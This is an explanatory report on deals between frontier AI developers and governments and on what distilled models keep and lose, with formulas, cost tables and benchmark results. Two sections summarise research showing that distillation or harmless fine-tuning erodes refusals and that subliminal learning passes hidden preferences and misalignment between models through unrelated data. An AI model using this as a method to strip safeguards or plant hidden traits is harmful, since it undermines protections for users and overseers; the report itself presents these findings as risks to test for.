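# Partnerships between frontier AI companies and governments for sharing distilled models, compute credits and talent

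## What do frontier developers offer governments, and what do they get in return?

Companies that build the most capable AI models have begun to sign agreements with governments, mostly foreign ones. The company may offer its models, computing power to run them, help with data centres, or training for officials and researchers. In return, the government provides customers, sites, electricity and political support, and sometimes money. OpenAI, the American company behind ChatGPT, signed with Chile in November 2026. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, signed with Australia in March 2026 and with Singapore in October. Google DeepMind's *Working with governments worldwide to benefit people through frontier AI* lists partnerships with the British, Singaporean and South Korean governments and with institutions in India.

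Microsoft is active too, as are Mistral in France and Cohere in Canada. The Chinese developers, which include DeepSeek, Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent, have far less income to spend on foreign governments. *Geopolitics of AI*, by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI computing power, puts the AI revenue of China's six leading AI firms at about 10% of OpenAI and Anthropic's combined revenue.

### The basic terms

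A frontier developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest level of capability. A partner country is one whose government has an agreement with a frontier developer based in another country.

Training a model produces its weights, the learned numbers that make it up. Anyone who has the weights can run the model without its developer. Running a trained model to get answers is called inference, and it uses computing power for every question. Developers usually keep the weights of their best models to themselves and sell API access, which lets a customer's software send requests over a network and get answers back.

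An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone may download and run, though its licence can still limit how people use it. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) points out that the licence for Meta's Llama rules out most military uses.

Much of the political interest in these deals comes from the idea of sovereign AI, meaning AI capability that a state can use and direct without permission from another state or a company. States disagree about how much of the technology they need to own to achieve this.

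### Four kinds of offer

Malta has the simplest kind of model offer. *OpenAI for Chile aims to train civil servants and back startups* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in May 2026 Malta agreed to give its citizens free access to ChatGPT Plus, OpenAI's paid subscription. OpenAI keeps the weights, so Malta is renting the model, regardless of who pays. To own a model, a government would need a copy of its weights, which it can already get without a partnership by downloading an open-weight model. One suggested way for a developer to hand over weights without giving away its best model is distillation, which means training a smaller model to reproduce a larger one's outputs, but such sharing is mostly still a proposal.

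The second thing developers offer is computing power, through compute credits. These are a prepaid or donated allowance for using a provider's models or computers, usually stated at list price and with an expiry date. Anthropic gives scientists credits for its API through its AI for Science programme. The Australian National University is one of four Australian research institutions in the programme, and a team there uses Claude to analyse genetic data on rare diseases (ANU, 2026). Anthropic valued its partnerships with Australian research institutions at AUD$3 million. When the credits run out, the scientists keep their results and any software they wrote, but pay the usual price to continue using the service.

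It is harder to tell who ends up owning infrastructure and know-how. In 2024 Microsoft and G42, a technology company from Abu Dhabi, announced an innovation lab in Nairobi as part of a $1 billion digital programme for Kenya. A lab or data centre in a partner country may belong to the state, a local firm or a foreign one. Liu and Turobov (2026), in *AI supply chain country report*, separate the countries where AI companies have their headquarters from the countries where the work physically happens. They link Swiss-headquartered companies to nine positions in the AI supply chain, but find only one on Swiss territory. Vietnamese firms hold one position, while Vietnam's territory hosts four. They stress that neither headquarters nor physical sites alone give a government control. Once construction starts, a partner country may own a building, or it may own nothing and gain only jobs and taxes;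 before then, it has only a promise. Know-how is different because local engineers who have learned to run a data centre can go on doing it.

Finally, developers offer people. OpenAI opened its first applied AI lab outside America in Singapore in May 2026, with S$300 million (about US$235 million) and roughly 200 roles (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic opens a Singapore office and signs an AI safety MOU*). The people in those roles work for OpenAI, and the Singaporean government can only hope that they stay in the country and eventually work elsewhere in it. Such workers often leave. Reportedly, only about a fifth of the AI researchers trained in India were still there in 2022. Training for a government's own staff is a safer gain because the developer cannot take it back.

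### How firm are the promises?

Many of these offers rest on a memorandum of understanding, a signed statement of intended cooperation that usually creates no legal obligation. The wording is noncommittal, as in the text published by the Australian Government, where "the parties intend to cooperate and align efforts". Chile's memorandum contains no commitment to invest or to buy anything, and Constantin notes that the two sides will settle later what each provides.

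Britain signed a similar document with OpenAI in July 2025. Tech Policy Press called its details sparse and saw it as one more step in embedding American technology firms in British public institutions. Engadget's *OpenAI is getting closer with the UK government* pointed out that the deal is non-binding, so Britain can switch to Anthropic if it makes a better offer. Both readings seem right. The memorandum leaves Britain free to switch, but a ministry that has rebuilt its procedures around one company's product may find it hard to do so.

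Some agreements go further. Abu Dhabi signed four deals with OpenAI in November 2026, covering permits and investments.

### Why few countries can train their own

Governments take these offers largely because most could not build a frontier model alone. Training one requires very many specialised chips in one place, and a few countries have nearly all of these chips. According to EPIC and IDEAS Research Institute's *AI Competitiveness Tracker* (2026), with data from November 2026, the United States has 72% of the world's AI chip computing power, China 9.9%, the European Union 5.1%, Japan 1.6% and Britain 1.2%. South Korea has 0.4% and Singapore 0.2%, and both are partners of Google DeepMind.

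Epoch AI reports almost the same American and Chinese shares for all the AI computing power that countries have acquired since 2022. The figures match so closely that they probably rest on the same underlying data, so neither set should count as independent confirmation of the other. The gap between the two countries appears to be growing. 何 (2026), in *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距*, a Taiwanese news report on Epoch's estimates, puts the American share of newly acquired computing power at 78% in the first half of 2026. China has about 18% of the world's AI chips but a smaller share of performance, because it relies on weaker chips, partly as a result of export controls.

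Other counts show a smaller gap between the United States and China. Li (2026), in *China's share of global computing capacity likely to reach 30% by 2030*, quotes Wu Hequan of the Chinese Academy of Engineering, who puts the US share at 46% and China's at 21%. Wu's figures cover computing capacity in general, which probably explains most of the difference. The AI chip figures are a better guide to capacity for training frontier models.

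Who owns the chips matters as well as where they are. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. So even the American government does not own most of the AI chips on its territory.

Money is the other barrier. Abecassis and colleagues projected that a leading training run would cost $1.1 billion in 2026 and $6.6 billion in 2028, and that the cost of the leading computing cluster would rise from $5.7 billion to $20.6 billion over the same period. Inference costs grow with the number of users but training costs don't, so a country of five million people that wants its own frontier model faces the same training bill as a country of three hundred million.

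Staying at the frontier also costs more than a single training run. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* finds that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Some of that presumably pays for serving customers. A state could do this on a smaller scale, but it would also lack the revenue those customers bring in.

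Abecassis and colleagues, however, conclude that mid-sized countries could build a frontier model if they pooled their resources, because Mistral and DeepSeek came fairly close to the frontier while spending less than the leaders, and 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers either come from or work in countries other than the United States and China. In their view, a country acting alone must either adopt foreign systems and depend on their owners, or hold back and grow weaker. A partnership with a frontier developer is a version of the first option in which the government has a chance to negotiate the terms.

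### What the developers gain

Most obviously, developers gain customers. A memorandum may include no purchase, but it helps the developer reach potential buyers in a government that buys a lot of software. Anthropic reports that more than 1,500 engineers at GovTech, Singapore's government technology agency, use its programming tool Claude Code.

Governments may have more to offer developers in sites and energy. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) models the finances of data centres in different countries and finds that how soon a site gets power matters most. A one-year delay costs an illustrative 100-megawatt American data centre more than $500 million over its lifetime, or over 5% of its total value. Doubling the price of electricity would cost it less. The paper ranks the United States and the United Arab Emirates at the top and Germany at the bottom,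 mainly because of how long projects take. These are modelled figures, not records of what companies have paid, but they suggest that a government able to speed up permits and grid connections has bargaining power even if its electricity is expensive. Capital Brief reported that Anthropic was exploring investments in data centres and energy in Australia, and OpenAI's head of country partnerships, George Osborne, has courted Canada for the same purpose.

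Local-language data is a more speculative gain for developers. Most leading models work best in English, and good text in smaller languages is scarce enough that Cohere ran a project, Aya, to collect data in dozens of them. A national archive or broadcaster could supply a great deal of this text, but it is unclear how often developers get such data through government agreements. In Singapore, by contrast, Anthropic is reportedly offering the government data from its Economic Index, which measures how people use AI.

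A company that helps a ministry with its plans can also expect a friendlier hearing when the same government writes rules for AI. Engadget linked the British memorandum to OpenAI's growing interest in working with governments. The developer's home government has its own reasons to help. The US Commerce Department's American SI Exports Program, which exists to help American AI firms win deals abroad, backs OpenAI's agreement with Chile. ("SI" stands for "Super Intelligence", which US government programmes now use in their official names in place of "AI".) When OpenAI (2025) launched OpenAI for Countries, its programme for such partnerships, it promised to act in coordination with the US government. It also said that partner countries would invest in Stargate, its data-centre project, and so in "continued US-led AI leadership".

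### What the governments gain

Governments want access to good models for their officials, firms and citizens, and some also want their experts to examine those models for dangers. Anthropic has agreed to share findings on new capabilities and risks with Australia's AI Safety Institute and to take part in joint evaluations. *Anthropic to work with Singapore to evaluate AI models* (Koh, 2026) describes a similar pledge of technical exchanges with Singapore. The European Union instead wrote into law a right to request access to frontier models, but it has struggled to get that access, including to Anthropic's Mythos model. A voluntary agreement is therefore not obviously weaker than a legal right, at least while the company wants to cooperate.

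Governments also seek skills and investment. Chile hopes to train civil servants and to get technical advice and mentoring for its startups. Singapore got OpenAI's S$300 million lab. A signing ceremony with a famous company also helps elected officials who want to show that their country is keeping up.

Of the things governments gain, influence over the developer is the hardest to find evidence for. Singapore will discuss testing standards and incident response with Anthropic, and may shape the company's practice a little. But a country with a fraction of a percent of the world's AI chips has few ways to make a developer change what it does. Its best leverage is probably something the developer needs from it, such as a site with power or a large public contract, and is strongest before the agreement is signed.

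### Where the deals fit in a wider scheme

The most developed classification of such arrangements comes from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation. Dennis, Manning and colleagues (2025), in *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing*, use "benefit sharing" for any effort to support and speed up international access to AI's economic or wider social benefits. They distinguish three forms:

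- sharing the resources for developing AI, which are computing power, technical talent, data and information about training methods
- sharing access to finished systems, through applications, APIs or open models
- sharing the financial proceeds, for example through cash transfers, a global fund or shares in AI companies

Each form has drawbacks. In a shorter summary of the work, Clare, Manning and Dennis write that sharing resources helps countries most in building their own AI, but may spread dangerous capabilities. Access is easier to arrange but needs safeguards against misuse. Money gives the recipient the most freedom, but it is hard to get anyone to pay, and it may do little for a country that wants to help develop the technology.

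They also distinguish three motives. Development means faster growth and better services in poorer countries. Self-determination means a nation's ability to develop, adopt and regulate technology according to its own values and interests, similar to what others call sovereign AI. The geopolitical motive covers winning allies, enlarging the market for a country's own companies, and making access conditional on safety standards.

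Dennis and colleagues discuss the motives mainly from the perspective of states, but companies could take part in all three forms of sharing. They could subsidise computing power or fund training, and Clare and colleagues also mention lower prices for models in poorer countries and commitments to give away profits above a certain threshold. Company partnerships therefore fit the three forms, with some adjustments. Malta's subscriptions count as access, while the labs in Nairobi and Singapore and the training in Chile count as development resources. Compute credits could count as either. Credits for raw cloud computing let a recipient train its own model, while credits for a developer's API, like those at the Australian National University, mostly let it use someone else's. There are almost no examples of the third form, sharing money. OpenAI has proposed national startup funds that would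 combine local money with its own, but it has also asked partner countries to invest in Stargate, which sends money towards the developer.

The scheme's categories of motive fit less well. A company's commercial interest has no category of its own and falls under the geopolitical motive, as something that also serves the home state's interests. A single deal can serve all three motives at once, but a ministry's hope for self-determination conflicts with the hope of the company's home government for influence. Dennis and colleagues warned that a country that plans around shared benefits and then loses them could end up more vulnerable than if it had never had them, and that exclusive contracts or bans on building competing models would make matters worse. They were thinking of a state going back on its word. A partner country might well have seen the events of June 2026 that way, when US export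 controls forced Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models.

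## What does a distilled model keep and lose?

A government that held a distilled model's weights could keep running the model through a withdrawal like the one in June 2026. The model's value depends on how much it retains from the original. Distillation preserves common knowledge well, but it is much less reliable at preserving rare facts, safeguards and the ability to do long tasks.

### How distillation works

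Distillation starts with a large model, the teacher, and a small one, the student. A developer collects questions or texts and runs the teacher on them, recording either its answers or the probability it gives to each possible answer. The developer then runs the student on the same inputs, measures the gap between the two sets of outputs, and adjusts the student's weights slightly to shrink the gap. The developer repeats this over many examples. In a language model, each "answer" is a token, a word or part of a word, chosen from a vocabulary of many thousands.

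The standard version comes from Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*. A model first produces a raw score for each possible answer. To turn the scores into probabilities, divide each score v by a number T, the temperature, then take exponentials and divide each one by their sum:

pᵢ = exp(vᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(vⱼ / T)

Suppose the teacher's scores for three answers are 4, 2 and 0. At temperature 1 the exponentials are 54.6, 7.4 and 1, which gives probabilities of about 0.87, 0.12 and 0.02. At temperature 2 the scores are halved to 2, 1 and 0, and the probabilities become 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The ranking is the same, but the second and third answers now count for much more in training. A student can come close to the teacher at temperature 1 just by learning to favour the first answer, but at temperature 2 it also has to learn that the second is a much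 better guess than the third. These small probabilities contain a lot of information about how the teacher generalises. Hinton and colleagues give the example of a picture of a BMW, which a good model is far more likely to mistake for a garbage truck than for a carrot.

The student's training minimises a weighted sum of two losses:

L = (1 − α) × CE(y, q₁) + α × T² × KL(p_T ‖ q_T)

- L is the total loss, the number that training tries to make small.
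- y is the correct answer in the training data, and q₁ stands for the student's probabilities at temperature 1.
- CE is the cross-entropy, the ordinary training loss: minus the logarithm of the probability that the student gives to y.
- p_T and q_T are the teacher's and the student's probabilities at temperature T.
- KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, Σᵢ pᵢ log(pᵢ / qᵢ), which is zero when the student matches the teacher exactly and grows as they move apart.
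- α, between 0 and 1, sets how much the teacher counts relative to the correct answers.

The factor T² is there because a higher temperature weakens the teacher's signal. The adjustments it causes shrink roughly as 1/T², and multiplying by T² restores the balance. (Hinton and colleagues wrote the second loss as a cross-entropy too. It differs from the KL divergence only by an amount that depends on the teacher, so the student learns the same thing.)

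Suppose a student gives the three answers scores of 4, 0 and 2, so it has the right first choice but the other two in the wrong order. If the first answer is correct, the student's ordinary loss is the same as the teacher's. But the second loss, the KL term at temperature 2 multiplied by T², is about 0.62, roughly three times its value at temperature 1, so training will correct the mistake.

Hinton and colleagues tested distillation on handwritten digits. A large network made 67 errors on the test images and a smaller one made 146. When the smaller network also learned from the large one's softened probabilities, it made 74. They then removed every 3 from the smaller network's training images. After they corrected its bias against answering "3", it still recognised 98.6% of the threes in the test, because the large network's probabilities for other digits contained information about what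 a 3 looks like.

### Probabilities or text

Only someone who can run the teacher can get all of its output probabilities. A country therefore needs the developer's cooperation to distil a closed model this way, but not to distil an open-weight one.

The alternative is to train the student on text that the teacher generates, which requires only API access. Training then uses only the ordinary loss, with each word the teacher chose treated as the correct answer. This gives the student less information. In the example above, a single sample would usually show only the first answer, and the student would need many samples to learn how the three compare. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, notes that developers use distillation to make smaller versions of their own models, and that OpenAI offers business customers tools to train custom versions of its models.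 Some companies also distil from other firms' models without permission.

*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes another weakness of training on the teacher's text. The student sees only situations that the teacher got into, so it gets no practice in recovering from its own mistakes, and when it works alone its errors accumulate over a long task. On-policy distillation avoids this by having the student write and the teacher score the result, but the teacher must then stay available throughout training. If the developer withdrew access halfway, the partner country would be left with a half-trained student, although a finished one would keep working.

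### Why size matters to a ministry

The memory a model needs is roughly its number of parameters (the individual weights) times the bytes each one takes up. Developers often store each parameter in 16 bits, or two bytes. Quantisation, which rounds the weights to fewer bits, can cut this to 4 bits, or half a byte.

The table below shows the hardware this requires, using cards with 80 GB of memory, such as Nvidia's H100, and whole eight-card servers for the larger model. Rental prices vary a lot, so the costs are based on an illustrative $3 per card per hour, all year round.

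| Model | Memory for weights | 80 GB cards | Yearly rental at $3 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion parameters, 16 bits | 16 GB | 1 | $26,000 |
| 8 billion parameters, 4 bits | 4 GB | 1, mostly empty | $26,000 or much less |
| 1 trillion parameters, 16 bits | 2 TB | 32 | $840,000 |
| 1 trillion parameters, 4 bits | 500 GB | 8 | $210,000 |

These are minimums for one running copy, and a popular service would need many. Real use also takes more memory than the weights alone. Von Rad, Cao and Geiger (2026), in *UniComp*, measured 20.4 GB for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model at 16 bits and 10.5 GB at 4 bits. Both versions fit on one high-end gaming card with 24 GB, so a health ministry could run the model on a workstation in its own building without sending patient records abroad.

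A trillion parameters is a reasonable stand-in for the size of a frontier model. Developers of closed models keep their parameter counts secret, but *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) estimates them from how many obscure facts each model can recall. The estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 is 4.7 trillion, with a range of 1.5 to 15 trillion. DeepSeek's V4 Pro, an open-weight model, has 1.6 trillion.

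Making the student can also be cheap. Von Rad and colleagues estimate that one 4-billion-parameter model distilled from the 8-billion-parameter Llama needs 120 to 140 hours of training on hardware with 20,480 GB of memory in total, equal to 256 of the 80 GB cards. That comes to about $100,000 at the same $3 an hour per card. Distilling from a frontier teacher would cost more, but most states would find getting access to the teacher harder than paying for the training.

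### What survives on ordinary tests

Von Rad and colleagues compared distillation with quantisation on more than 40 datasets. The table gives the percentage of the original model's score that each smaller version kept. The distilled models have about 4 billion parameters, and the quantised ones keep all the original parameters but store each in 4 bits.

| Version | Knowledge | Reasoning | Languages and bias | Following instructions |
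|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, quantised | 99.8 | 87.4 | 96.5 | 100 |
| Llama 8B, distilled | 95.1 | 61.4 | 65.3 | 44.7 |
| Qwen 7B, quantised | 99.0 | 95.4 | 99.7 | 100 |
| Qwen 7B, distilled | 91.9 | 57.3 | 94.1 | 91.1 |

Distilled models keep most of their knowledge but lose much of their reasoning ability. On MATH-500, a set of hard mathematics problems, the Qwen model's score fell from 75.6% to 15.8% after distillation. The knowledge scores somewhat overstate what the model knows, because the tests are multiple choice and it can get some answers right by guessing.

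If a government already has the weights, quantisation looks like the better way to save memory. The quantised Llama model takes up 5.4 GB on disk, against 8.5 GB for the distilled one, yet it does better in every column. The distilled model is faster, at about 69,000 tokens a second compared with 38,000. But quantisation can only shrink a model a few times over, which isn't enough to fit a trillion-parameter model on a single card.

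These results probably understate what distillation can do. Von Rad and colleagues looked only at students cut directly from their teacher, and a student that had already been fully trained might keep more. Even then, reasoning seems difficult to keep. In *An Alternative Trajectory for Generative AI*, Belova, Kansal and colleagues (2026) argue for many small specialist models that run locally instead of one giant model, which would suit a government with a few well-defined uses. They concede that a model of 3 to 32 billion parameters, trained on excellent material from one field, can have good recall and fluency but still lack depth of reasoning. To address this, they propose generating training examples from formal rules and maps of how facts connect.

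### Long tasks

Governments increasingly want agents, which are models that carry out many steps on their own, but a student learns less of this ability. Kopiczko, Blankevoort and Asano (2026), in *CoT-Proxy*, trained two of Alibaba's Qwen3 models on records of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna performing tasks. OpenAI's API hides the model's full reasoning, so the records contained only its actions and the short reasoning summaries that the API returns. AppWorld tests whether an agent can operate everyday apps for a user, and SWE-bench Verified tests whether it can fix reported problems in real software. The figures are percentages of tasks completed.

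| Model | AppWorld | SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna (teacher) | 89.3 | 88.2 |
| Qwen3-4B before distillation | 7.3 | 2.7 |
| Qwen3-4B after | 48.2 | 27.8 |
| Qwen3-32B before distillation | 11.5 | 5.8 |
| Qwen3-32B after | 59.1 | 35.2 |

The gains are large, especially since the AppWorld students learned from just 270 recorded attempts. The students still complete only about a third to two-thirds as many tasks as their teacher. They are even less dependable than that suggests, which matters for an office that needs the same procedure to work every time. AppWorld groups its tasks into scenarios, and the teacher completed every task in 82% of them, compared with 31% for the small student and 34% for the larger one.

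The strongest possible teacher may not be the best one for a government to request. *Agentic Large Language Models* describes small students that learn more from a weaker model's short reasoning than from a frontier model's long chains of thought. Kopiczko and colleagues' results fit this only in part. With an open teacher whose full reasoning was visible, the small student scored higher on AppWorld when it learned from summaries (34.5%) than from the full reasoning (29.2%). But replacing that teacher with the much stronger GPT-5.6 Luna, under the same recipe, raised the score to 48.2%. A strong teacher seems to help as long as the student doesn't have to copy its long reasoning.

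Training on more data does not guarantee a better agent. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) lists scores for agents built on Qwen3-32B on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a test of work at a computer's command line. An agent trained on 490,500 recorded attempts scored 27.4%, while one trained on only 5,700 scored 31.5%.

Further training can close much of the gap. *SWE-TRACE* (2026) adds reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and training rewards its successes. Its 4-billion-parameter agent scored 38.9% on SWE-bench Verified and its 30-billion-parameter agent scored 63.5%, compared with 74.2% for Google's Gemini 3 Pro. A country whose engineers can do this training would get far more from a distilled model than one that uses it as delivered.

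### Rare facts and smaller languages

The high knowledge scores above come from questions about widely known things. A ministry will often ask about its own country's laws, places and institutions. These may appear in the training data only a few times, and a small model does much worse on such rarely covered subjects.

Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, asked 38 models to list scholarly references on 24 topics and checked whether the references existed. With the largest Llama model, at 405 billion parameters, 72% were fully correct. At 8 billion parameters only 30% were, and the checks could find no real source for 42%. They fitted a curve to the results:

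quality = σ(1.48 log₁₀ P + 0.46 log₁₀ S − 5.19)

Here P is the number of parameters in billions, S is the number of scholarly works on the topic, and σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) keeps quality between 0 and 1. For a topic with 10,000 works, the curve gives a quality of about 0.12 for an 8-billion-parameter model and 0.62 for one with 405 billion. The curve explains about 60% of the variation in quality. The study covers only references in English.

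Using a larger model doesn't fully solve the problem. DeepSeek V4 Pro, the largest model in the study, scored 0.90 on climate change, which has 1.2 million works, but 0.43 on preventing school dropout in rural areas, which has 32. An education ministry might ask about a topic like the second one.

Better training methods may not soon close the gap in factual knowledge between small and large models. Li tested 93 open-weight models of known size on 1,400 questions of increasing obscurity and found that accuracy rose by about 16 percentage points for each tenfold increase in parameters. On that trend, accuracy would fall by about 33 points between a model with a trillion parameters and one with 8 billion. Newer models did no better than older ones of the same size, even though small models have improved quickly at reasoning. The likely reason is that a model can work out the answer to a mathematics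 problem but has to store the year a particular museum opened. Li cites earlier research estimating that models store about 2 to 4 bits of factual information per parameter. At 2 bits, 8 billion parameters would hold 2 GB of facts and a trillion would hold 250 GB.

Neither study tested distillation directly, but a better teacher model cannot increase a student model's capacity. However, some of the loss seems to be a failure of recall. *LUMOS* (2026) tested facts that appeared only once in training and found 54% accuracy at 7 billion parameters and 68% at 32 billion, where guessing would give 25%. The models could often recognise such a fact among several choices but could not reliably state it. The practical remedy, which Smith and colleagues recommend for rare topics, is to let the model look things up. For example, a small model that can search an archive of national law needs to read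 the law well but doesn't have to remember it.

The evidence on smaller languages is mixed. In von Rad and colleagues' comparison, distillation lowered the Llama model's score on a knowledge test in 14 languages from 56.0% to 42.5%, a much bigger drop than on the equivalent English test. The Qwen model's score fell from 60.5% to 53.4%. The losses were not consistently larger for languages with little training data. *Kakugo* (2026) used distillation to teach such languages to a small model. Scores improved significantly in Javanese and Yoruba but fell in Telugu and Bengali. The method worked best where existing small models were weak, so a country whose language already works tolerably in a small model should test whether the method helps before paying for a special version.

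### Do safeguards survive?

Developers train their models to refuse dangerous requests, and a partner country might assume that a distilled version will refuse them too. Budathoki, Dhakal and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment*, using three pairs of models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families. The smaller model in each pair, the student, had 2 to 3 billion parameters and had already learned to refuse. The researchers used ordinary, harmless instructions to distill the larger model into the student, then sent the student harmful requests.

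On most tests, the student models complied with more harmful requests after distillation, even though no one had added harmful material to the training data. The Llama student complied with 12% of the harmful requests in HarmBench, a standard collection, before distillation and 40% after. The Gemma student went from 16% to 51% on SORRY-Bench, another collection. The changes were much smaller for older and simpler attacks.

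Part of the damage depends on formatting. Chat models use markers to show where each speaker's turn begins and ends. When Budathoki and colleagues left these markers out of training, the Gemma student's rate rose only to 19%, but the Llama student's still reached 30%. Leaving them out is therefore a partial fix, and it also reduced the improvement in following instructions.

Ordinary fine-tuning, meaning further training on one's own data without a teacher, did similar harm. With the same harmless data and the usual chat format, it raised the Gemma student's rate on SORRY-Bench to 53% and the Qwen student's rate on HarmBench from 18% to 32%. A main reason for wanting the weights is to adapt the model to local needs, but a ministry that fine-tunes a distilled model on its own correspondence could unintentionally weaken the model's refusals, and wouldn't find out from tests of how well the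 model does its job. Across 17 compressed models, von Rad and colleagues found no relationship between how much ability a model kept and how much safety it kept.

A smaller experiment, *Black-Box Behavioral Distillation Breaks Safety Alignment in Medical LLMs* (2025), trained a general model on the answers of a medical one. The trained model gave unsafe answers to 43 of 50 harmful medical prompts, compared with 33 for the medical model and 23 for the general model before training. Because the medical model was often unsafe, it is hard to say how much of the result comes from distillation itself and how much from imitating that particular model.

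Training a distilled model on refusals can make it less safe. *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety* (2026) found this in students trained on about 28,000 refusals written by OpenAI's o1-mini. *SafeSteer* (2026) had more success with on-policy distillation. Its teacher refused nearly everything, including harmless requests, but the students picked up the safety behaviour without the excessive caution. So developers can pass safeguards on, but it takes deliberate work and testing. The safest assumption for a government is that a distilled model's refusals are unproven until someone has measured them on that exact version, and that they need measuring again after every round of fine-tuning.

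### Traits that pass through unrelated data

A student can also pick up traits that nobody meant to teach it. In 2025 Alex Cloud and colleagues reported an effect they called subliminal learning. They gave a teacher a trait, such as a love of owls, and had it produce unrelated material, such as lists of numbers. They filtered out anything that referred to the trait and trained a student on the rest. When asked for its favourite animal, the student often named the teacher's. They also found that misalignment, a tendency towards harmful behaviour, could pass between models in the same way.

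van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026), in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, repeated the animal experiment and extended it. Each teacher received an instruction to love a particular animal, actor or politician, and then continued sequences of numbers or chess moves. Each student trained on 10,000 of these continuations. For comparison, a control student trained on continuations from a model without the instruction.

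The effect reappeared and was strongest for politicians. In one case, the control student, a Qwen model, named Donald Trump in about 0.06% of its answers, while the student of a teacher that favored Trump named him in about 78%. Looking through the data wouldn't have revealed the problem. A simple classifier trained to distinguish numbers generated by a teacher that favored pandas from ordinary ones did barely better than chance.

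The effect was also inconsistent. It was weaker with chess moves than with numbers, a few animals became less popular after training, and Ministral, a model from France's Mistral, showed almost no effect. The tests covered simple preferences in three small models, so they were very different from a full-scale distillation.

Researchers disagree about how general the effect is. It seems to depend on teacher and student sharing a base model. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) reports that it disappears when they don't, while *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) says only that it is most consistent when they do. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) attributes the effect to LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones fixed. Van der Weijden and colleagues used LoRA too. Cloud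 and colleagues also found the effect in OpenAI's models, but OpenAI doesn't disclose how its fine-tuning service works, so those results can't show whether the effect depends on LoRA.

*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) traces the trait to a single direction in the model's internal activity. Removing that direction from the training data stopped the transfer across several LoRA settings, which suggests a possible defence for whoever controls the teacher model.

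Much of the risk to a partner country depends on how the developer made the small model. A student cut down from the teacher's own weights, like the distilled Llama model above, is more worrying because it shares the teacher's origin. A country probably runs less risk if it trains an unrelated open-weight model on a frontier model's text. In either case, inspecting the training data is a weak check. The receiving government would do better to test the finished model, including on subjects unrelated to its intended job, such as domestic politics.

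## On what terms can a distilled model be shared with another country?

A government that uses a distilled model without holding its weights is as likely to lose access as it would be with any other rented model. The terms of sharing therefore matter as much as the model's quality. Developers can share a distilled model in four main ways.

| Route | Who holds the weights | Who may modify the model | Can the developer revoke access? | Example |
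|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public open-weight release | Anyone who downloads them | Anyone, within the licence | Not to existing copies | Google's Gemma, used by Ukraine |
| Weights licensed to one government | The developer and that government | The government, as far as the contract allows | On paper, but hard to enforce | OpenAI at Los Alamos, for its own government |
| Permission to distil through an API | Whoever the agreement names | Whoever holds the student | To the teacher, yes; to a student the customer holds, no | OpenAI's distillation tools for businesses |
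| Small model hosted by the developer | The developer | Mainly the developer | Yes | Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash |

Public release gives the recipient the most favorable terms. Google has used distillation from larger models to train Gemma, its family of small open-weight models. Ukraine is now adapting Gemma into a national language model and needed no special agreement to do so. Google could stop publishing new versions, but it can't delete Ukraine's copy. A developer can also release a distilled model while charging for the larger model it came from. CNAS gives the example of Black Forest Labs, which distilled its premium image generator into smaller open-weight versions.

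Licensing weights to a single government would let a developer share a model without publishing it. OpenAI set a precedent with its own government in January 2025, when it agreed to run one of its reasoning models on a supercomputer at Los Alamos National Laboratory. But that was a leading model rather than a small distilled one, and it stayed in the United States.

Google has come closer to a cross-border case by selling a version of its Gemini models that runs on a customer's own premises without an internet connection. In 2025 it named Singapore's GovTech as a user. The weights are then in the partner country, but the customer can't freely copy or change them. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) lists trusted execution environments as one way to enforce this. These are sealed areas of a chip that hide data even from the machine's owner. A sealed model protects a government's privacy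 and keeps working if the network goes down, but the government may still need the developer for updates and licence renewals.

Distillation through an API is already a commercial product. When OpenAI launched its distillation tools in 2024, the student was one of OpenAI's own smaller models and stayed on OpenAI's machines. The customer got a cheaper model suited to its work but did not receive the weights. A government that wants the weights needs further permission to train its own model on the teacher's outputs. Developers generally refuse this in their standard terms to anyone building a competing model.

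The fourth route is ordinary API access to a small model. Google said in 2024 that it had distilled Gemini 1.5 Flash from the larger Gemini 1.5 Pro. Google retired Flash 1.5 in 2025, and any ministry that had built a service on it had to move to another model.

### National models built on open weights

Most existing sharing happens through public release. The Tony Blair Institute's *Open Source* (2026) names India, the United Arab Emirates and Sweden as countries with national models built on existing open ones. It calls these models "distilled", but uses the word loosely, for compact models that a country builds on an open model and fine-tunes for its own language and culture. Making one does not have to involve training a student model on a teacher model's outputs.

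In the paper's foreword, Oleksandr Bornyakov, Ukraine's acting minister of digital transformation, explains the choice of Gemma by saying that "sovereignty means owning the adaptation layer, not paying for a black box". This is a modest idea of sovereignty, because although Ukraine owns its changes and can keep running the adapted model, Google decides what the next Gemma can do.

Singapore has reduced its reliance on any single supplier. AI Singapore, a national research programme, has built versions of its SEA-LION model on Meta's Llama, Google's Gemma and Alibaba's Qwen. Much of the project's own contribution is its data, one of the largest multilingual collections for South-East Asian languages, which it can reuse with a new base model.

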